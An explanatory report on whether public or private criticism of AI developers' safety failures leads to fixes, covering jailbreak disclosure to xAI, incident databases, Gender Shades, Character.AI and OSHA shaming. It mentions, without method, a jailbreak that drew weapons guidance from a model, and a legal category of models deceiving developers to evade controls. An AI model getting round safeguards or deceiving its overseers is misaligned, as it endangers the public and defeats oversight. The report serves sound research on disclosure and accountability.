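# Does public or private criticism of AI developers' safety failures lead to fixes?

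## What counts as criticism, as a safety failure and as a fix?

People who find faults in an AI system after its release have to decide whom to tell. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, found that a technique could bypass a model's safeguards and produce dangerous weapons guidance. Barton-Cooper reported this serious failure to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at the email address it gives for such problems, and received only an automated reply. Publishing the technique would have made it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it, but saying nothing would have left xAI free to ignore the problem. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) described the unanswered report publicly in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, but withheld the technique.

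A critic in that position can tell the company privately, tell the public, or notify the company and then publish. Which of these gets the failure fixed, for which kinds of failure, and under what conditions? The answer depends a good deal on how we define "failure" and "fix", and the evidence is lopsided in a way that is easy to miss.

### Three kinds of safety failure

The most familiar safety failure is a product that behaves harmfully. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear's chatbot would discuss sex in explicit terms and explain where to find knives, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). The group's researchers drew out these answers, so the failure existed whether or not any child had heard them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre,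 Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "flaw", which it defines as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It keeps "incident" for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The weakness Barton-Cooper found was a flaw on the day of the report, even if nobody had exploited it.

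A company can also fail by skipping a safety process or breaking a promise about one, even if no product misbehaves. Many such promises concern documents. A model card, which some developers call a system card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its testing, risks and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Other promises concern external testers, which are governmental or independent bodies that examine a model with the developer's permission, unlike researchers who write in uninvited. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, is one such tester.

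In California, a developer that neglects these documents may now be breaking the law as well as its promises. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), certain developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must publish a framework and must post a report before they offer a new model to others. They must also give the state assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents.

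Developers also keep some incidents quiet. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the self-driving car company Cruise reported a collision to Californian regulators but left out key details about how its car had dragged a pedestrian. The full severity came out only under outside scrutiny.

What a company has to report depends on which definition of an incident applies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they disagree about whether harm must have occurred. The European Union's AI Act requires harm for a "serious incident", while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. SB 53 mostly requires harm, but makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test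 designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The exception covers some misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions or instructions. AIAAIC, another public repository, defines an incident as an event "that becomes public", which excludes events that stay secret and so limits the repository's use for studying secrecy.

European rules give companies between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm. California gives them fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to authorities, so a company can fully meet its legal duty without the public learning about the incident.

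One event can involve several failures that need separate fixes. If an AI agent damages a customer's files and the developer hides it, a full fix requires both repairing the agent and publishing an honest account of what happened.

### Three routes for a critic

Private criticism means telling the developer about a failure through a channel the public cannot see. Examples include an employee's memo, an external tester's findings and a submission to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults. Public criticism means naming the developer and the failure where anyone can read it. It need not include instructions for reproducing the failure, as the article about xAI shows. Notice before publication means telling the developer first, then publishing after a set time or once the developer replies. The established form in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which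 the finder reports a vulnerability privately and publishes once the vendor has fixed it or a deadline has passed.

People move between these routes. Barton-Cooper, for example, started privately and ended up in public. Notice differs from an ordinary private complaint because the company knows from the start that publication is coming. A non-disclosure agreement has the opposite effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both attach such agreements to their bounty programmes for jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company reading one of those submissions knows that the sender cannot publish without its consent. Two emails with identical wording can therefore put very different pressure on a company, and it would be a mistake to count both simply as "private reports" and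 expect the same results.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman set out a general theory of how firms, organisations and states learn that they are getting worse. People who notice the decline can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Exit signals that something is wrong, while voice also identifies the problem. Fewer people complain where leaving is easy, but loyalty can keep them around long enough to complain. Later scholars pointed out that exit and voice can work together, as when an employee resigns and explains why.

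Private and public criticism are both forms of voice, but they differ in who else hears the criticism. Exit is a rather poor signal of AI safety failures. A customer who cancels a chatbot subscription tells the developer almost nothing about which safeguard broke, and a person harmed by a system somebody else was using has no subscription to cancel. Companies also can't count on catching every failure themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

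### From a statement to a confirmed change

Companies can respond to criticism with an apology, a statement or a promise, but only a change that removes or reduces the failure counts as remediation. The outcomes below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | What it looks like | Does it count as remediation? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An apology, a denial, a promise to investigate | No |
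| Published document | An overdue model card, an account of a hidden incident | Only where the missing information was itself the failure |
| Product change | A new filter, an age limit, a withdrawn feature | Yes, if it reduces the failure, and for as long as it lasts |
| Changed policy | A new rule for releases, a rewritten testing procedure | Yes, once the company follows it |
| Confirmed change | Outsiders check and find the failure gone or reduced | Yes, and on the best evidence |

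The published document is the difficult row, because whether it counts as a fix depends on the failure. If a developer promised a model card and did not produce one, publishing it later repairs that failure, although it comes too late for anyone who relied on the model in the meantime. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, a document describing the problem does not fix it. The last row differs in kind from the others. An outsider's check gives everyone else a reason to believe that a product change was made, but it does not add to the change itself.

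Researchers who study the aftermath of AI harms draw similar distinctions. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into acknowledgement, attribution of responsibility, remedy and reform. An action counts as "substantial" only if it has tangible results beyond words, such as a refund, a redesigned product or a change of policy. Pi and colleagues separate relief for individuals from changes to the system and from wider structural reform, with a further category for cases that end in little or nothing. Both schemes give credit for compensation. That is reasonable for judging whether the people harmed received justice, but a company can pay a victim without changing the product, so compensation alone is not remediation.

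Kumma went through several of these outcomes in about two weeks. The consumer group's report came out on 13 November 2025. OpenAI then said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), and the toymaker took the bear off sale. It was available again by 27 November, which an account from Santa Clara University attributes to a review that the company itself called rigorous. The bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. Withdrawing the toy dealt with the failure for new buyers while it was off sale. Swapping the chatbot was a product change, but whether it was also remediation depends on how the new bear answers a child, which the company's description of its own review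 doesn't show. Pi and colleagues found more generally that such successes are often partial or reversible, and that systems an institution has abandoned can reappear elsewhere.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even a real fix that follows criticism may have had another cause. FoloToy faced bad publicity and a suspension by OpenAI within days of each other. The suspension followed the consumer group's report, so publicity probably deserves some credit, but an outsider cannot tell whether publicity alone would have led to the fix. In other cases, the company may have already scheduled the fix before the critic published. Companies have a motive to claim this afterwards, whether or not it is true, and usually only dated internal records could settle the matter.

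A bigger difficulty is that private successes tend to leave no public trace. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty programme forbids participants to disclose even resolved findings without its consent, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. In *URGENT*, the independent security researcher Adam Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI about a fault that leaked private data between ChatGPT users. Uzonyi reported it through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such submissions. OpenAI reopened the report, validated it and paid $2,000, and Bugcrowd now lists it as "resolved". By Uzonyi's account, OpenAI had still not approved publication because its analysis after the fix was under way. If Uzonyi had stayed silent, the public record would not include this successful private report.

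Private criticism that fails is hidden too, until somebody loses patience and goes public. The databases that researchers use to study AI incidents therefore have gaps both where private criticism worked and where it didn't. The AI Incident Database invites companies to respond to entries about them, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that none of the responses appeared to come directly from a developer or deployer. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may underestimate remedies because it can miss internal changes that companies never disclose. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns against the related error of treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

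Counting only public cases can badly understate how often private criticism works. Suppose that researchers send a company 100 private reports in a year. The company quietly fixes the problems in 60 and does nothing about the other 40. Researchers publish 10 of those 40 and give up on the rest. An outsider who collects every public case will find only those 10, so private criticism will appear to work 0% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. If the company lets five of its 60 fixes become public, the outsider will find 15 cases with five successes, or one in three, which is still little more than half the true rate.

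Now suppose that within six months the company fixes seven of the 10 published failures (70%) and 12 of the 30 whose finders gave up (40%). At the 40% rate, the company would have fixed about four of the published failures without any publicity, so publishing caused only roughly three of the seven fixes.

Even that calculation holds only if the 10 published cases resembled the 30 abandoned ones. They probably did not, because people are more likely to publish problems that are serious or easy to explain. The 60% also does not show that private criticism works better. The company may have fixed the easy problems when asked privately, leaving only the hard ones for critics to publicise.

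A company can also create the opposite distortion by announcing 60 resolved reports without mentioning the other 40, which makes its private channel look flawless. To correct either distortion, an outsider would need to know the total number of reports, what became of each one, and how long it took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would publish such figures for jailbreaks, including how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

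## How do companies usually respond when challenged in public?

Companies usually respond to a publicised failure by making a statement, and much less often by changing the product. The largest count comes from Xiao and colleagues, who studied all 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC repository received before December 2024. Three researchers read the entries and noted what each party did after the harm. They then sorted the responses in 200 of the incidents into ten kinds of action, such as a lawsuit, a recall or a payment to victims. For the full set, they used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to label each party's actions from the entry's summary and linked news articles.

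Acknowledgement (a public outcry or a statement by the party responsible) appeared in 54% of incidents, and attribution (an investigation or a lawsuit) in 47%. Only 28% led to reform and 15% to remedy. An incident can count in more than one category. The table lists the actions a company might take itself.

| Response | Incidents | Share of all 1,060 | Incidents in which an AI company took this action |
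|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | 489 |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | 72 |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | 97 |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | 109 |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% | 29 |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | 53 |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | 39 |

In some of these statements, companies defended their products. For instance, when Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

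The "remedy" heading covers fines, criminal charges and dismissals as well as compensation, so most of that 15% is punishment, which may not change the product. The "reform" heading is closer to remediation, but it includes new laws. A better measure is how often a company redesigned, recalled or withdrew something. That happened in somewhere between 109 incidents (10%), if the three actions always overlapped, and 245 (23%), if they never did.

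The researchers checked the model against human coders on 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of action. The model identified the actions correctly 87% of the time and the parties behind them 79% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that statements far outnumber changes, but the counts of rarer actions are less certain. For example, the model found 47 withdrawals, but if it missed one in 1% of the other 1,013 incidents, the true figure would be about 57.

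These percentages cover failures that reached the news, whether or not anyone demanded a fix. Of the 1,060 incidents, Xiao and colleagues found a public outcry, such as a protest, petition or online backlash, in only 95 and a lawsuit in 176, so at least 789 had neither. A company may well stop at a statement if nobody has pressed it to change anything. Press exposure alone can also fail to bring about change. The news organisation ProPublica exposed problems with a violence-analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had supplied to the Rikers Island jail, but the jail kept using it. Regulators, by contrast, imposed 101 of the 114 penalties in the data.

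The pattern is similar in the AI Incident Database, whose editors have tagged official company responses since 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* examined the 163 reports they had tagged, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five contained an official, proactive acknowledgement by a developer or deployer. Most of the rest recorded the reactions of victims and lawmakers, or remarks a company had made when a journalist or regulator asked. Companies often comment when asked but seldom volunteer an account of what went wrong, which helps explain why statements are so common in the other database and official responses so rare in this one. Even the five official responses said little about what the company had learnt or would do differently.

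News coverage gives a more favourable impression. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found a "mitigation" in 6,893 of them, or 71%. But they counted articles, so a heavily covered incident counts many times, and their mitigations include apologies and lawsuits. They also added a category called "Avoidance and Denial" for organisations that rejected responsibility or disputed the harm.

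### Do incidents change what companies disclose?

Companies that file with the US securities regulator (SEC) have a more formal place to admit to a failure. They must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' filings before and after 1,901 AI incidents. Language models assigned each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of 24 types of risk, such as privacy or security weaknesses. The researchers then checked whether the company had warned about that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

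Companies' risk disclosures rarely changed after an incident. In 950 cases the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident, and in 845 it disclosed it both before and after. Companies added a new disclosure after only 99 incidents (5%). Nearly two-thirds of those 99 began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were disclosing a wider range of AI risks, so the incidents may not have prompted the change. Companies rewrote a warning to refer to the particular technology or harm after just 23 incidents, as Tesla did when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash. They reported the incident themselves in 33 cases, fewer than 2%.

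A company can fix a product without changing its filings. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the disclosure rules. Filings are meant to inform investors, so a harmful failure that costs a very large company little may never appear in them. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

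### Six ways of resisting a demand

Pi and colleagues studied what happens when people do demand something. They found 87 candidate cases by searching the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from two academic studies and the news. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new. One researcher coded all 43 and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12, mainly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled those by finding more sources. The researchers chose the cases for their variety, so the sample can show how organisations resist but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

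Some organisations denied responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

Others denied or played down the harm. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, had replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. When a user complained about Tessa's advice, a NEDA vice-president accused the user of making the complaint up. NEDA acknowledged the problem only after others confirmed it.

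Organisations also tried to restrict who could challenge them and where. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York, but a court rejected this. Others defended their systems on the merits. In 2020 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called an algorithm for grading school-leavers "robust" and "dependable". His government abandoned it shortly afterwards.

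Another defence was secrecy. The state of Idaho claimed that its formula for setting budgets under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, was a trade secret. Some organisations made small concessions or delayed. Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for intrusive monitoring of its warehouse workers and continued the monitoring during the appeal.

Most of these defences eventually failed, but a failed defence can still be useful to the organisation. The challengers in Idaho sued in 2012. Because they could not examine the formula, they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court found the state in contempt because it still had not complied with the settlement.

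### Why some challenges succeed quickly

Pi and colleagues coded each case by its level of outcome, and some cases count at several levels. By a rough count, 16 of the 43 challenges led an organisation to abandon a system or a planned use of one, while only five led to a technical repair. Fifteen produced wider reform and seven brought relief to individuals. Thirteen had produced no real change, although nine of those were still going on in 2026.

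Organisations in this sample abandoned systems about three times as often as they repaired them, whereas Xiao and colleagues found more than twice as many redesigns as withdrawals. The most likely explanation is that organised campaigns often ask an organisation to stop using a system, and that many organisations in this sample could go back to having people make the decisions.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the outcomes:

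- **Harm that people can see and trace.** Challengers did better when they could link a concrete harm to one organisation's decision. In a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, the alleged discrimination involved thousands of applicants and many employers, and the case remains unresolved.
- **Coalitions and visibility.** Groups that worked together could attract attention and make it more costly for the organisation to do nothing.
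- **The cost of giving in.** Organisations compared this with the cost of resisting, and moved faster when they had a workable alternative.
- **Enforcement.** Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion and the destruction of the pirated datasets. European regulators fined Clearview AI heavily, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction.
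- **Framing.** A complaint about one case may win a remedy for one person. Challengers who want the whole system to change usually have to show that the case belongs to a pattern.

One factor cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, a large coalition does not help much if no authority can enforce the result. Proof of harm matters most at the start, and enforcement once the challengers have won a promise or a ruling.

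The evidence on traceable harm is less clear than this list suggests. In about 45% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, one organisation both built and ran the system, which should make blame easy to assign. Yet *From Incidents to Insights* found that these made up only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Knowing who is responsible does not seem to be enough to get a response, and may help only once someone with leverage demands one.

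To see how the factors combine, Pi and colleagues compare four challenges that succeeded within a year with three that did not succeed.

| Case | What the critics objected to | What giving in would involve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Health Care, 2020 | An algorithm left front-line staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccines | Letting people allocate the doses | Stanford dropped the algorithm within days |
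| UK A-level exams, 2020 | An algorithm lowered nearly 40% of grades | Using teachers' grades | The government reversed the decision within days |
| NEDA's Tessa, 2023 | A chatbot for people with eating disorders gave weight-loss tips | Switching off a new chatbot | NEDA suspended it the next month |
| Lee-Luda, 2020–21 | A South Korean chatbot produced hate speech, and its maker had used private data without consent | Suspending a new product | Scatter Lab suspended it, then released a new version in 2022 |
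| Project Nimbus, since 2021 | Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government, which protesters say aid military occupation | Leaving a $1.2 billion contract that forbids withdrawal | The contract continues |
| São Paulo metro, since 2022 | The metro uses facial recognition on passengers | Giving up a security system it had already paid for | A judge suspended the system, but a court overturned the decision |
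| Pause letter, 2023 | Developers were racing to build more powerful AI | Halting the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | No pause followed |

Pi and colleagues point to two obstacles in the three unsuccessful cases. The harm lay largely in the future, so critics had more trouble proving it and showing who was to blame. The demands also threatened something the organisation cared about a great deal, such as a binding contract, an investment in security or, for the pause letter, the commercial direction of the whole industry. In the four quick cases, the harm had already happened, one organisation had clearly caused it, and that organisation could respond without giving up much. Publicity does not explain the difference, because all seven challenges had it. Thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed the pause letter, and it started a worldwide debate.

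All three unsuccessful challenges faced both obstacles, so the comparison can't show which matters more. Other cases among the 43 can help separate the two. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photos on customers' devices for child sexual abuse material. Although the loss of privacy that critics feared hadn't happened yet, Apple paused the plan the next month and later cancelled it. In 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition after 26 organisations campaigned for the ban, also mostly because of harms they expected. Neither Apple nor the city had to give up something it already depended on.

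Visible harm does not guarantee a quick result. In 2016 an algorithm in Arkansas sharply cut home-care hours for nearly half the people in a state programme. The state did not replace the algorithm until 2019, and the litigation lasted until 2023. These cases suggest that how much an organisation would lose by giving in matters more than whether the harm has already happened.

Google's record is consistent with this. In 2018 more than 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google could let Maven expire, but the terms of Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, do not allow it to withdraw. The comparison is imperfect because the public protests against Nimbus have involved hundreds of workers, not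 thousands.

### How far this applies to AI developers

These findings are limited evidence about AI developers. Both Xiao and colleagues and Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which miss quiet fixes, and neither study could show that criticism caused the changes it recorded. More than a third of the 43 challenges targeted public bodies, and of the four quick successes, only Lee-Luda involved a company whose main product was the AI itself. The "AI corporations" that Xiao and colleagues counted also include firms that only use AI. An organization that only uses AI can drop it more easily than a company that depends on selling it for income. A hospital, for example, can go back to allocating vaccines by hand.

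Many of the 43 cases are about copyright, wages or the site of a data centre rather than safety failures. None concerns a missing system card or a broken safety framework. The nearest equivalents are broad demands to slow down, which achieved little. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work on more general AI, and 30 days passed without any reported dialogue with the company.

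Character.AI's restrictions on minors are a more useful example because they involve a developer and a dangerous product. The company runs chatbots that many teenagers used as companions. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after a final conversation with one of them. His mother sued in October, and other families followed in December, when the Texas attorney general also opened an investigation. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech and not a product. In 2025 a judge rejected parts of its motion to dismiss the case. The company updated its policies in July, and in October it announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November.

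Character.AI made this change before any of the families had won their case. Pi and colleagues credit press scrutiny and regulatory pressure, and note that the company had a workable alternative in age verification. But the lawsuits, the investigation and the publicity overlapped for about a year, so an outsider cannot tell which led the company to act. The new limits also applied only to minors, so the company did not have to give up its whole business.

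## Is there evidence that criticism itself causes the fix?

A single case like Character.AI's cannot show what the company would have done without criticism. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing companies that critics named with similar companies that critics didn't name. The best-known attempt in AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

### The Gender Shades audit

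In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing collections of test photographs were a poor guide to how such products handle darker skin, because 79.6% of the people in one collection and 86.2% in another had lighter skin.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru therefore built their own benchmark, a fixed set of test photographs of members of parliament. It covered 1,270 people from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, according to Kairos, a facial recognition company that Buolamwini later tested too. Women made up 44.6% of the set and people with darker skin 46.4%. The researchers classified skin types using a dermatologists' scale, then compared error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and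 lighter-skinned men. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (O'Brien, 2019) gives error rates of up to 34.7% for that group, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

The researchers ran the tests in May 2017. On 19 December, they sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed and told them when it would come out. The *New York Times* reported the study 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and linked to a version that named all three. Buolamwini presented the results at a conference on 24 February. This process closely followed the coordinated disclosure used for software security holes, but applied it to bias. The researchers named several competitors at once so that if one improved its product, the others would not want to be left behind.

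### What the retest found

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the three original products and two that the first audit had not named, from Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for their products fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

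The paper reports the falls with a per cent sign, but they are percentage points, because each is the 2018 error rate minus the 2017 one. For example, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by about half, from 34.7% to 16.97%, which is a fall of 17.7 points.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
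|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

Outsiders ran the second test, so these changes are confirmed. Outside testing matters most for IBM, which had rerun a version of the audit itself and reported an error rate of only 3.46% for darker-skinned women. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found that the software still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six, almost five times the rate IBM had reported.

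The companies could have tuned their products to the test. The researchers had not given them the benchmark, which made this harder, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for someone to rebuild it. The improvement also applied to only one task, and a company can fix what a critic measured without fixing a closely related failure. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a related task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

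### Would the companies have improved anyway?

The table lacks the data the argument most needs, which are 2017 error rates for Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had run this test on their products that year, so nobody knows how much either had changed. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 55% in May 2017, it would have fallen by about 24 points without anyone naming the company, well within the range for the companies that the audit named. If it had been 32%, Amazon would have made almost no progress. The retest is consistent with both possibilities, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can draw no conclusion about how quickly the unnamed products improved.

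The two groups also differed from the start. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked their companies for market share, influence and the functions their products offered. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because news had emerged that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Both had already encountered criticism. Kairos's chief executive had written an article about bias in the technology. A coalition of civil rights groups had demanded that Amazon stop supplying its Rekognition system to governments, in a letter of 22 May 2018 published by the ACLU of Northern California (2018). The letter concerned who was buying Rekognition rather than its error rate on women's faces, which was still high three months later.

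The pattern of improvement is only weak evidence that the audit caused it. Darker-skinned women gained most and lighter-skinned men gained almost nothing, but the products already made hardly any mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so nearly any general improvement would have produced a similar pattern.

The companies' statements at the time are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, Microsoft also described changes to its training data and testing meant to make the product work equally well across skin tones and genders. The commentary nevertheless concludes that the retest "does not prove" that the audit caused the companies to respond. That seems right about the comparison with Amazon and Kairos, but IBM's and Microsoft's announcements make it likely that the audit at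 least led them to do the work sooner. There is much less evidence for Megvii, partly because Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources.

Even if the audit caused the fixes, it is hard to tell which part of it did, because it combined a private warning, a publication date, press coverage and a ranking against competitors. The release dates are a partial clue. IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Counted from the December notice, IBM's release falls on 23 February, two weeks after the *New York Times* article and one day before the conference, where Buolamwini linked to IBM's updated results. Two weeks is very little time to retrain, test and release a product, so IBM had probably started work while the criticism was still private. Microsoft and Megvii released theirs more than four months after the article, so their dates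 can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the publicity. None of the three companies faced private criticism with no prospect of publication.

### How the companies replied

IBM was the most welcoming. Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, told O'Brien that he had answered an email from Buolamwini "pretty much right away", and that their contact had influenced a new IBM database of a million faces. But IBM had taken the photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr without giving the people who uploaded them a chance to consent to this use. Microsoft declined to comment, and Megvii did not immediately reply.

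Amazon fought back. Buolamwini had emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. The retest came out on 24 January 2019, and in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. Wood made several objections:

- The researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, but drew conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person.
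- They had not said what confidence threshold they used. Amazon recommended 99% for police work.
- They had used an outdated version, since Amazon had made "a significant set of improvements in November".
- Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 images, covering six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy.

ITIF (2019), a Washington technology think tank, also complained that headlines about the study had confused facial analysis with facial recognition. The distinction is real, but it doesn't change the gender errors the study found. AI researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio replied in April that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other, and NIST's results later that year supported them. IBM's two very different error rates show that Wood's point about thresholds has some merit.

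The version that the researchers tested in August was current at the time. But if Amazon's own test was sound, its November update fixed much of the problem before the paper reported it and after Buolamwini had emailed Bezos privately. Amazon did not say what prompted the update. It may have been a response to the email, the dispute over police use or the example of competitors, or it may have been a routine release.

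Larger changes came later and had a different trigger. During the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. Microsoft later announced that it would stop offering gender classification, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded and which has an interest in the audit's legacy, links the limits on police sales to the murder of George Floyd and growing opposition to surveillance, as well as to its own work.

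### Press releases about workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines those that break safety rules, unintentionally came much closer to running a proper experiment. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached a cutoff of $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. It did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it.

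The economist Matthew Johnson used this rule in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the local paper. If workplaces just above the cutoff later differ sharply from those just below it, publicity is the most likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

A 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* compares inspections with fines within $10,000 of the cutoff, looking at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Many inspections follow accidents or complaints, which publicity might make more or less frequent, so Johnson could check the results against inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Fines did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, and workplaces on the two sides had similar characteristics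 beforehand, which suggests that neither employers nor inspectors were manipulating the amounts.

Regional offices followed the rule only loosely. A fine above the cutoff made a press release roughly 25 to 30 percentage points more likely, so Johnson had to scale up the results to estimate the effect of a release. In one version of the calculation, nearby workplaces received fines about 13% lower when the first workplace's fine had been just above the cutoff. Exceeding the cutoff made a release 24 points more likely in that version, which implies that an actual release cut nearby workplaces' fines by about 45%.

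On the main measure, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at nearby workplaces, a 73% drop. Serious accidents also became less common. By comparison, an ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release.

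That number is so high because an inspection improves one workplace, while a newspaper article reaches many. In a 2022 talk, Johnson estimated that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. The 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections, so the exact number depends heavily on the method. The 73% figure appears in both versions, so it is the safer one to remember.

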